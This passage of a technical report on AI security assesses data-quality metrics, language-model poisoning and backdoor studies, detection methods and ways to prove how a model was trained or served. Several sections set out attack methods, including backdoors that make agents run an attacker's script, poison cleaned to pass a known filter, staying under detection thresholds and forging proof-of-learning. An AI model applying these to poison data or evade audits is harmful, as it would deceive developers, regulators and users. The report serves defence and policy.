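### The 18 ETSI metrics

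ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), published as TR 104 180, gives definitions and formulas for 18 measures of data quality. Only some of them bear on security:

| Use in security | Metrics |
|---|---|
| May expose errors or careless tampering | Completeness, accuracy, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, redundancy, label quality, measurement bias |
| Help staff trace a problem to its source | Lineage, traceability |
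| Protect secrets and personal data | Confidentiality, anonymity |
| Show whether data arrives when needed | Availability, timeliness |
| Mostly concern fitness for purpose | Reliability, precision, coverage, representation bias |

The integrity metric is the most likely to mislead a security assessor. ETSI's definition mentions unauthorised changes, but the simplified formula it offers is an average of three other scores:

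integrity = (completeness + accuracy + consistency) / 3 × 100%

The formula does not compare the data with an earlier copy. If somebody changed 500 of the insurer's labels from "paid" to "fraudulent", the score could stay at 100%, because every field would still be full, valid and consistent with the rules. A single hash comparison would reveal the change. But blank fields lower the score even if nobody has altered the file. ETSI's worked example, which has ten customer records with gaps, a duplicate and a customer listed as 150 years old, scores 91%.

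ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. The first was a NASA simulation of 100 jet engines running until they failed, with 20,631 rows of sensor readings. The dataset scored 100% for accuracy, completeness, precision, availability and integrity, but the accuracy test covered only 192 readings from one sensor on one engine. The test took the acceptable range from the average and spread of those same readings, so a sensor that was wrong throughout would still have passed.

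The engine data scored 75% for traceability because its documentation left the units of some sensors unclear. Such confusion arises easily, and ETSI's own report is inconsistent about the units of a temperature sensor, giving its valid range as 640 to 645 °C in one place and 640 to 645 °R in another. Degrees Rankine (°R) start at absolute zero and are the same size as degrees Fahrenheit, so 640 to 645 °R is only about 82 to 85 °C. A range check would miss the inconsistency because the same readings pass under either unit.

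The second dataset holds 32,561 records from a 1994 US census database, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was 99.1% complete after ETSI counted question marks as missing values, and it contained 24 pairs of identical records. About 10.9% of the women earned more than $50,000, compared with 30.6% of the men. The ratio between these rates is 0.36, and a ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning of bias. ETSI rated the risk of re-identification as very high because age, race, sex and country together could single out one person. It also found that every field was in plain text.

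ETSI's label check on this dataset covered only the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000. All of them had the high-income label, so the score was 100%. More than 99% of the labels were not checked, and an attacker could have altered any of them without affecting the score.

The metrics are still useful for finding ordinary faults, and ETSI recommends turning them into a formal specification with standard test methods. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the working group has also built an open-source tool that scores datasets. An assessor could reasonably ask for the scores as evidence of quality, but would need other evidence about tampering.

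### How few documents can plant a backdoor

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the model grows. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. The amount of clean text mostly grew with the model, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

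Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

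The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and it is a simple behaviour to learn. Their largest model was small compared with current models, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one easy behaviour, and a standard should not treat it as a general safety threshold.

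### From gibberish to commands on a user's computer

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script at any time.

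In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which a user might type in an ordinary request. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

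| Model size | Ordinary folder path | Rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, such as in a programmer's note about a routine repair. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent were far less effective, reaching 3.2% for the folder path on the largest model. A plain technical note is also harder for filters to spot than a fake transcript.

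Hu and colleagues also tried just 2,500 documents, with the rare punctuation as the trigger. In a single run on the largest model, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish, and saw a much stronger effect. The near-constant number of documents they found may not carry over to harmful actions, but this experiment can't settle the question because all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text.

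*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a mathematical study, reports that in its experiments with gibberish and language switching, a model's sensitivity to poison depended on how far training had progressed as well as on the model's size.

### What filters catch

Filters work well against attacks that leave visible traces. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a dataset whose poisoned examples contained the odd word "BadMagick", and both caught every poisoned example. One filter compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and the other asked a language model to judge each example.

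They then built an attack designed to leave no such traces. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They used about 100 search patterns and a language model as judge to find and delete every answer that referred to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, the answer to a question about converting 15 °C to Fahrenheit was just "59°". Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target.

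| Attack | Filter | Poisoned examples caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagick" | Word frequency | 100% | 0% |
| "BadMagick" | Language model judge | 100% | 6.0% |
| Phantom Transfer | Word frequency | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Phantom Transfer | Language model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

For Phantom Transfer, the false-alarm rate is the share of a clean dataset, made in the same way, that the judge flagged. The judge flagged a larger share of the clean data than of the poisoned data, so it did worse than random flagging. Even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, it caught no more than 5.8% of the poisoned data.

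The team had cleaned the poison with GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the defender later used to look for it, which helps explain the failure. An attacker who knows which filter a company uses can do the same by running the poison through that filter and submitting only what passes. A detection rate measured on old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work against an attacker who has a copy of it.

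Rewriting every answer with another model helped somewhat. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 44% of its answers to questions about its favourites after the rewriting, compared with 66% after the fully informed judge had filtered the data. Random deletions gave about the same result as the judge's filtering (64%).

In most of these tests every training example was poisoned, which is closer to what a dishonest dataset supplier would do than a stranger who slips in a few records. Small amounts of poison can also escape detection. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones, built from a set of mathematics problems. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors in several configurations, along with a language model judge, and most configurations found none of the poison.

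Searching for triggers has a more basic limit, because some attacks have none. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes poisoning in which the task itself activates the behaviour, so no string in the data would stand out as a trigger. For example, a poisoned model might insert a chosen name whenever it writes a story. About ten examples, or 1% of the fine-tuning data, were enough for a realistic attack of this kind.

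False alarms can matter as much as missed poison. If 100 of the insurer's 100,000 claims are bad, a filter that catches all of them but also flags 6% of the good claims will raise about 6,100 alarms, of which fewer than 2% will be real. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than 500 hours. For a web-scale dataset, missed documents matter more. If an attacker planted 25,000 gibberish documents and a filter removed 99% of them, the remaining 250 would match the number that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

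### Whether clean data dilutes poison

When there are few poisoned examples, the NSA guidance suggests adding enough clean ones to outnumber them, so that the model "forgets" them. This was reasonable advice in May 2025, but later experiments have had conflicting results. Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data made little difference. Draganov and colleagues found that the percentage of poisoned examples did matter for Phantom Transfer. In their experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so extra clean data should weaken that attack.

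In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), diluting poisoned fine-tuning data sometimes strengthened its effect on small open-weight models. The planted traits were mostly harmless, such as a fondness for owls or a 19th-century persona, but they included harmful behaviour in a chat model. A developer who doesn't know which attack is in the data can't know whether dilution will help, so a standard shouldn't accept dilution as the only safeguard.

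### How many records a person has to read

Human review is slow, but its chance of success is easy to calculate. Let *f* be the share of bad records and *n* the number that a reviewer reads, chosen at random. Each record has a chance of 1 − *f* of being good, so the chance that all *n* are good is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one bad record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 100 bad records among the insurer's 100,000, *f* is 0.001. The chance that a sample of 1,000 contains at least one bad record is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To raise that chance to 95%, the insurer needs to sample ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 records, which takes 100 hours to read at two minutes each. The formula treats the draws as independent, so a reviewer who never reads the same record twice has a very slightly better chance.

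These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad record on sight, but nobody could recognise "59°" as poison, because it is the correct answer. If *r* is the chance of recognising a bad record, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *rf*)^*n*. A reviewer who recognises half of the bad records has to read about 6,000 records for the same 95%, and one who recognises a twentieth has to read about 60,000.

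Provenance records can greatly reduce the number of records a reviewer needs to sample. Suppose all 100 bad records are among the 500 that the labelling contractor changed. One in five of those is bad, so a random sample of 14 would give a 95% chance of finding one. The insurer should therefore sample each source and each contractor separately, and take more from those it has less reason to trust. If a reviewer finds a bad record, the provenance record shows which others the same source supplied or the same contractor changed.

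Checking documents at random is an impractical way to find poison in web-scale data. Of the tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model, about 1.6 in every million were poisoned. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, a reviewer would have to read roughly 1.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one.

### Testing the trained model

Ordinary performance tests are poor at finding backdoors. After initial training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents almost never issued the malicious command without the trigger, so they would have looked normal to a tester who didn't know it.

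A more promising method compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for the trigger-free poisoning described in *PoisonForge*. Their program works in two stages:

1. It gives both models the same text for each of 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to the next word. It keeps the three tasks where the models differ most.
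2. It collects responses from both models on those tasks and looks for words or phrases that the fine-tuned model keeps repeating and the original never uses. If new content of this kind appears in at least 60% of the responses, the program reports poisoning.

The second stage is necessary because fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model's predictions. Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models from two families, each trained on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It detected poisoning across a range of settings, worked better against stronger attacks, and raised few false alarms on clean models.

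An attacker who knows about the 60% threshold could stay below it by making a slogan appear in only half of the responses, and might also do so with many different slogans that each appear rarely. Both approaches would weaken the attack, so the test still limits the damage. The auditor also needs access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. An insurer that fine-tuned an open-weight model for a few known tasks could meet both conditions, but a customer who can use a model only through an API often could not.

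Draganov and colleagues also audited the trained models. Asking a model directly about its preferences exposed the simpler attacks, but worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the poisoned models from clean ones.

The insurer can design narrower tests because it knows what a dishonest claimant or garage would want. It can submit pairs of claims that are identical except for the garage's name and see whether the decisions differ. It can also train a second model without the contractor's 500 relabelled claims and examine the cases where the two models disagree. Staff can use these differences to choose which records to read, but a difference doesn't prove an attack, since the contractor may have misread the instructions.

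The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, has a subclause on acceptance criteria for its security tests. Given the results for Phantom Transfer, a provider's test report would be more informative if it included the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate, and stated whether the simulated attacker had access to the detector.

Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check a deployed agent's actions than to guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue the harmful command, and a separate program can block that command or ask a person to approve it. A claims handler's review similarly protects the insurer only if the handler examines the claim instead of just accepting the model's draft.

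## Proving how a model was trained

Statistical tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether a particular record was in its training set, as Akgül, Borg and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). Stronger evidence has to come from the training run, and it has to show that the model resulted only from a given dataset, program and configuration.

Suppose the insurer hires a company to fine-tune its model. The company returns an adapter, the small file of extra weights, and says it used the approved 100,000 claim records and the agreed settings. But it may have added records of its own, stopped early to save money or edited the weights afterwards. Its signature on the adapter would be valid whether or not it had done any of these things.

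### Signed build records

Ordinary software has a similar problem, because a finished program does not show which source code it came from. Many software companies therefore publish signed build records. They often use in-toto, a framework for signed statements about the steps in a software supply chain, with SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA defines what a build record contains and grades how well the build platform protects it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes an SLSA record as covering the product, the builder, the build definition, the parameters and the dependencies.

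An in-toto statement has a subject, which is a file with its hash, and a predicate, which is the claim about that file. A training job fits this form well if the dataset and base model count as dependencies. A simplified statement for the insurer's adapter might look like this, with shortened hashes:

```
SUBJECT
  claims-adapter.safetensors     4b7e...d210

PREDICATE: SLSA provenance
  Builder:       training company's job platform
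  Build type:    fine-tuning, template 3
  Parameters:    rank 8; batch size 64; one pass; seed 7041
  Dependencies:  base model      9d13...e6f8
                 training data   2c9a...51b7 (Merkle root)
                 training code   f08e...a34c
                 software image  61d5...0b92
  Started:       7 April 2026, 08:00 UTC
  Finished:      7 April 2026, 11:42 UTC
```

SLSA grades builds from level 0, which has no requirements, to level 3:

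| Level | Requirement for a build | Equivalent for a training job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists | An engineer's script writes the statement, which anyone could edit |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | The job platform signs the statement |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from them | The training code cannot reach the key, and other jobs cannot interfere |

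These records take little work to produce, since the platform only has to hash some files and sign a short text. Their main weakness is that they can be incomplete. Even at level 3, the specification only requires platforms to make a best effort to list dependencies. A job could download 250 undeclared documents while it ran and still receive a genuine level 3 record. An early version of SLSA had a fourth level that required builds to run without network access, but version 1.0 left it out. A standard for training should restore that rule and require the platform to supply the listed files and block everything else.

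Engineers often restart a long training run after a hardware fault or change the learning rate partway through. Each restart should have its own statement that lists the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as a dependency. Otherwise someone could edit the weights between two properly recorded jobs.

A sceptic can check some ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. Spoczynski and Melara note that random processes, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific optimisations make this harder for models. They also find that current approaches lack an efficient way to bind attestations about training data to the resulting model. A build record can assert that link, but the assertion is only as trustworthy as the platform that signed it.

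### Training in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment lets the insurer rely less on the company's word. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The insurer inspects the training program and notes its hash.
2. The training company loads the program into a trusted execution environment that covers both the processor and the GPU.
3. The insurer checks the hardware's attestation against that hash and only then releases the key that decrypts the claim records.
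4. The program hashes its inputs, trains the adapter, hashes the result and signs a statement that links them. The signing key never leaves the environment.

Physical attacks on the hardware can defeat this protection. The attestation also remains valid even if the approved program fetches a file from the web, so the insurer has to make sure the program rejects any input whose hash is not on the approved list.

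Akgül and colleagues measured an overhead of 3–6% when they ran part of their fine-tuning system in such an environment. However, that part enforced the rules for selecting records, while the gradients (the numbers that tell the program how to adjust each weight) and activations stayed outside. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the overhead of protecting a whole GPU training run.

The slowdown depends heavily on how much data enters and leaves the GPU, because the system has to encrypt it. The insurer's 100,000 records, at up to 2,048 tokens each and four bytes per token, come to at most about 0.8 gigabytes, so the slowdown should be modest for a run that fits on one GPU. It should be larger when training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model across several GPUs, because they have to exchange about 14 gigabytes of gradients at every step.

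Some governments may also be unwilling to rely on such hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that an international agreement cannot depend on chips from a handful of companies. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. An insurer that already buys its GPUs from one of those companies has less reason to object to relying on that company's hardware.

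### Why honest runs differ

The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the results. In practice, two honest runs on the same data usually end with slightly different weights, so their hashes do not match. Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest. The order of addition can therefore change the answer. In the common 32-bit format:

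(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Numbers of this size are 8 apart in that format, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect.

A GPU divides long sums among thousands of threads and may add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish, so the same sum can give different results in different runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trace these differences to matrix calculations, communication between GPUs, and attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. The differences are tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced.

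A verifier who cannot expect an exact match has to set a tolerance, which gives an attacker room to hide changes. Suppose the verifier accepts any result within distance ε of the reported weights, and the trainer has saved 16 checkpoints. Each re-run starts from a checkpoint the trainer supplied. The trainer could shift the weights by almost ε in the same direction before saving each one. Every check would pass, yet the shifts could add up to nearly 16ε.

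Engineers can avoid the problem by forcing the software to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report bit-for-bit identical results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, with 1.6–8.2% more running time. The overhead is much higher when engineers split individual layers across GPUs. The deterministic settings for that case cut communication bandwidth by 64–89%, and a custom replacement is still only a design. The verifier also needs the same type of GPU and the same software versions, since another chip may add numbers in a different order.

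### Proof-of-learning and how people forged it

A verifier can save money by re-running only part of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the trainer keep the dataset, regular checkpoints and a list of the examples used between them. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one and accepts the result if it matches the recorded checkpoint within the tolerance.

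Jia and colleagues defined dishonest forgery as any strategy that needs less computation than honest training. This definition suits disputes over model ownership, since a thief who has to redo all the work gains little. It works poorly for data audits, because a company that wants to hide a forbidden data source may be willing to do extra computation.

Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported a successful forgery. The forger has the finished weights but not the real training history. As *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes the attack, the forger trains honestly for a few steps, then slightly alters some training examples so that a single step on them appears to lead to the finished weights. The forgery takes less computation than honest training. The original design guarded against sudden jumps by checking the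 largest updates first. This check catches a jump that training on the listed data cannot reproduce, but training on the altered examples does reproduce the forger's jump, within the tolerance.

A forged training history can also make it impossible to say which data produced a model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that when a second history reaches the same weights from different examples, some examples seem both to have been used in training and not to have been used.

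### From proof-of-training-data to Training Witnesses

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, a protocol in which a verifier checks the checkpoints for traces of the listed data. A language model briefly fits the examples it has just trained on more closely than others. Each checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the batches listed just before it, and the verifier can test for this without repeating the training.

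The test is much better at finding missing data than added data. If the trainer skipped a listed batch, its expected trace is absent, but if the trainer added an extra batch, the traces of all the listed batches are still there. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) compared this approach with its own and found that the former could not reliably detect additions.

Liu and Sharma returned to re-running training updates, but moved most of the work to the trainer's machines. Their software logs a signed entry for every update and re-runs a random 1% of updates during training. Saving complete checkpoints would be slow, so the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result. A change that doesn't affect this result has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect by re-running the update. For a model with 2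 billion parameters, the software added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

The researchers also tried to defeat their method on a 100-million-parameter model. They searched for weights that would change the model's behaviour without changing the small result, but found none that also preserved what the model had learned.

Sampling has a limit, however. If the software checks each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one of *k* dishonest updates is:

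1 − 0.99^*k*

An attacker who spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates would have a 92% chance of being caught, but only a 1% chance if all 250 went into a single update. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly through training, which made them easier to detect.

The system also has to protect its checking program, which runs on the suspected trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography, which disguises the program's code so that the trainer cannot extract its keys or imitate it. They describe this protection as an engineering assumption, but it is a weak one for a regulator because cryptographers broke the best-known early white-box design in 2004. Liu and Sharma's formal proof instead assumes a cryptographically secure attestation method, which would be slower.

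*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a different arrangement, in which the trainer does not do the checking. Network taps would record evidence during the run, and verifiers would later re-run random samples in isolated facilities. Zero-knowledge proofs would be a fallback once they mature.

### How zero-knowledge proofs of training work

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel et al., 2023) defined what such a proof should guarantee for training. The trainer can keep the data and weights private, and the verifier need not repeat the run or trust a chip.

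The trainer's software, called the prover, rewrites the training as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. It then publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix all the values in the equations. Random challenges test whether these values satisfy the equations, and a false value would almost certainly fail. Each entry in a matrix product, for example, is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck can test a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds because each round halves the number of terms. Functions such as exponentials are hard to write as equations, so the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

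Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Proving one fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). This is partly because GPUs are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, this means allocating about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

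*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proofs do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The verifier's software encodes the procedure, so it is in effect public.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning, step by step

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, which Akgül and colleagues presented in October 2025, is meant to cover a complete fine-tuning run. It has five stages:

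1. **Commit.** The trainer builds a Merkle tree over the examples, with the source, licence and preparation of each. It also hashes the starting model and a manifest of the settings. An outside registry can record these values before training begins.
2. **Sample.** A public random seed determines which examples go into each batch, so anyone can recompute the selection. In private mode the selection stays hidden, and the trainer proves only that every example belongs to the committed dataset.
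3. **Prove each update.** The prover shows that the program calculated the loss (the model's error), the gradients and the new adapter weights according to the manifest. The base model stays frozen. Each proof contains a hash of the model before and after the update.
4. **Combine.** The software folds the separate proofs into one per pass through the data, and then into a single proof for the run.
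5. **Verify.** The verifier checks the final proof against the hashes from the first stage.

Stage 2 also prevents a trainer from choosing a harmful order for genuine data. Stage 3 stops anyone from secretly adding an extra update, because the hashes would no longer connect.

Akgül and colleagues tested the system on texts of 2,048 tokens, using adapters of rank 8 and 16 (a higher rank means more trainable weights). Proving each update took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 at rank 16, on a server with two to four GPUs. Combining 10,000 proofs on four GPUs took another 8.7 minutes. The final proof was about 4 megabytes with one proof system and 6 with another, and a laptop verified it in under 0.2 seconds. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2–3%.

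The paper doesn't name the base model or give its size, so readers can't judge how these times would carry over to the insurer's model. The times are also surprisingly short. If each update covered the stated batch of 64 examples, the system proved more than 100 times as many examples per GPU as zkLoRA, a similar system tested on named models, did in its fastest result. A small base model might explain the difference. The description of the runs is also inconsistent, because 200,000 examples in batches of 64 make 3,125 updates, but the paper reports 10,000 updates per pass.

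The proofs also allow some error, because they replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers and approximate some functions. Akgül and colleagues limit the error in each update and report that attempts to exploit this tolerance failed. They give no figures for small errors that are all in the same direction over thousands of updates.

### The largest model with a training proof

By late 2026, the largest model with a published training proof had 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached this size with two models, OPT and LLaMA-2. Each proof covered one adapter update from one training example. The proving times in the table below exclude the time to compute commitments, which was another 156 to 554 seconds in *zkLoRA*.

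| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | A whole run | 600 s | 30 s |
| Kaizen | Image model, 10.1 million | One training step | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| zkLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion | One adapter update, one example | 122–249 s | 1.9–3.7 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not named | A whole fine-tuning run | 16.8–31.2 s per update | Under 0.2 s |

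The figures for Garg and colleagues and for Kaizen, a 2024 system, come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *zkLLMPoT* also presents a system that handles 13 billion parameters, but this one proves how well a finished model performs on test texts. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the texts, which prevents the trainer from tuning the model to a known test. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. However, the proof does not show how the model acquired its abilities, and the auditor would miss a backdoor unless the test texts happened to include its trigger.

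Nobody has proved the full pre-training of a large language model in this way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They propose proving only random samples of the work, using the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, with network taps as an independent check. They expect this to add 2–10% to the cost of training and think a working prototype is possible within about 36 months, though they list 13 open problems.

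### Proving that nothing else went in

To prove that a record was used in training, a trainer needs evidence that it was in the committed dataset and that an update used it. Proving that a record was not used is harder. The trainer has to account for every update between a known starting model and the final weights, because any unrecorded update could have used any data.

Even a complete account of training covers only what happened after the starting point. The insurer could prove that its fine-tuning used the 100,000 approved claims and nothing else, but it could not show what data the base model was trained on. If the base model contains a backdoor, a perfect proof of the fine-tuning will not reveal it.

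With a complete account, the trainer can prove that a particular record is not in the dataset. If the insurer sorts its Merkle tree by claim number, it can prove that claim 48,213 is absent by showing that claims 48,212 and 48,214 are next to each other. For this proof to hold, someone must also check that the whole tree is sorted.

Such a proof covers the record, not the information in it. A trainer could leave out a forbidden document but include a reworded copy, or use another model to write new examples from the document. The Phantom Transfer experiments showed that generated answers can pass on a model's preferences even when they look harmless. Detecting this requires honest provenance records for the generated data, because the training proof does not check whether the committed examples are legitimate.

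### What the insurer can do and a regulator can require

With 100,000 records and batches of 64, the insurer's run takes 1,563 updates. Proving them would take 7 to 14 hours at the speeds Akgül and colleagues report. At the speeds Liao and colleagues measured, one GPU would need 141 to 289 days to prove one update for each of the 100,000 records, not counting work on commitments.

| Method | Extra cost for the insurer's run | Who or what the insurer has to trust | Evidence that nothing else went in |
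|---|---|---|---|
| Signed build record | Almost none | The company's job platform | Only if the platform blocks other inputs |
| Trusted execution environment | Probably small on one GPU | The chip manufacturer and the inspected program | Strong, if the program accepts only approved files |
| Transcript with 1% re-runs | Up to about 19% more time | The checking program on the trainer's machine | Weak against a few dishonest updates |
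| Zero-knowledge proof | Hours or months, depending on the system | The proof's mathematics and software | Strong, within the proof's tolerance |

For a run this small, it would be simpler for the insurer to have the whole run repeated. The training company would use deterministic settings and hand over the code, the settings and the random seed. An assessor would then run the job on the same type of GPU and compare the new adapter's hash with the original's. If the hashes match, the declared inputs are enough to produce the model without any hidden data. The assessor would need access to the claim records and could do the work on the insurer's premises.

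The re-run should take place soon after training, because nobody can repeat the run exactly once the insurer deletes a customer's claim. An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can still be checked after a deletion, which is an advantage for models that stay in use for years.

A regulator could reasonably require signed build records now for high-risk systems. The records should meet the equivalent of SLSA level 3 and list every dataset, and the training job should have no access to anything not listed in them. For fine-tuning that fits on one machine, the regulator could also require deterministic settings so that an assessor can repeat the run. It could accept a trusted execution environment as an alternative when the data is too sensitive to share, but making one compulsory would tie developers to a few chip manufacturers.

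It is too early to require zero-knowledge proofs of training. Only one system here is claimed to cover a complete training run on a language model, and that model's size is undisclosed. The proofs at 13 billion parameters each cover a single update. For large pre-training runs, a regulator can ask for signed records and retained checkpoints, but for now it would still have to trust much of the developer's account.

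## Proving how a request was processed

After checking how the training company produced its adapter, the insurer pays a hosting company to run the model. The contract names the base model, the adapter and 16-bit weights. It also requires a filter that removes bank details from each claim before the text reaches the model. The hosting company could save money by running a smaller model, storing the weights at 4 bits (which takes about a quarter of the memory), or switching off the filter when its servers are busy. Someone inside the company could also load an altered model. In each case the insurer would still receive a fluent draft about the right claim, and couldn't tell from one draft which model wrote it.

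### Audits of commercial services

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one interface. They put 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events to 24 models through the developers' own interfaces, and trained a classifier for each model on features of the answers, such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the final answer was correct. They then put the same questions to each gateway five times. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of the answers from the official interface. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of the answers, and at three of them less than half.

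A low share suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, because a gateway also changes the answers if it adds its own instructions to each request. Billing was easier to check, and one gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices and its own token counts implied.

Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 academic papers. To measure the error rates of their two tests, they set up three endpoints that served the stated model and three that secretly served another. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the unswapped cases and missed 5% of the swaps. Model equality testing, which checks whether the answers from two endpoints follow the same distribution, wrongly flagged 4.7% of the unswapped cases and missed 18.7% of the swaps.

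Fingerprints were misleading both when they matched the advertised model and when they did not. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet accuracy on a hard mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should do far worse, so the fingerprint may well have identified the wrong substitute. Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, despite the sharp fall in its medical accuracy described earlier. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model but cut its reasoning short to save money. A reseller's price did not predict the loss of accuracy.

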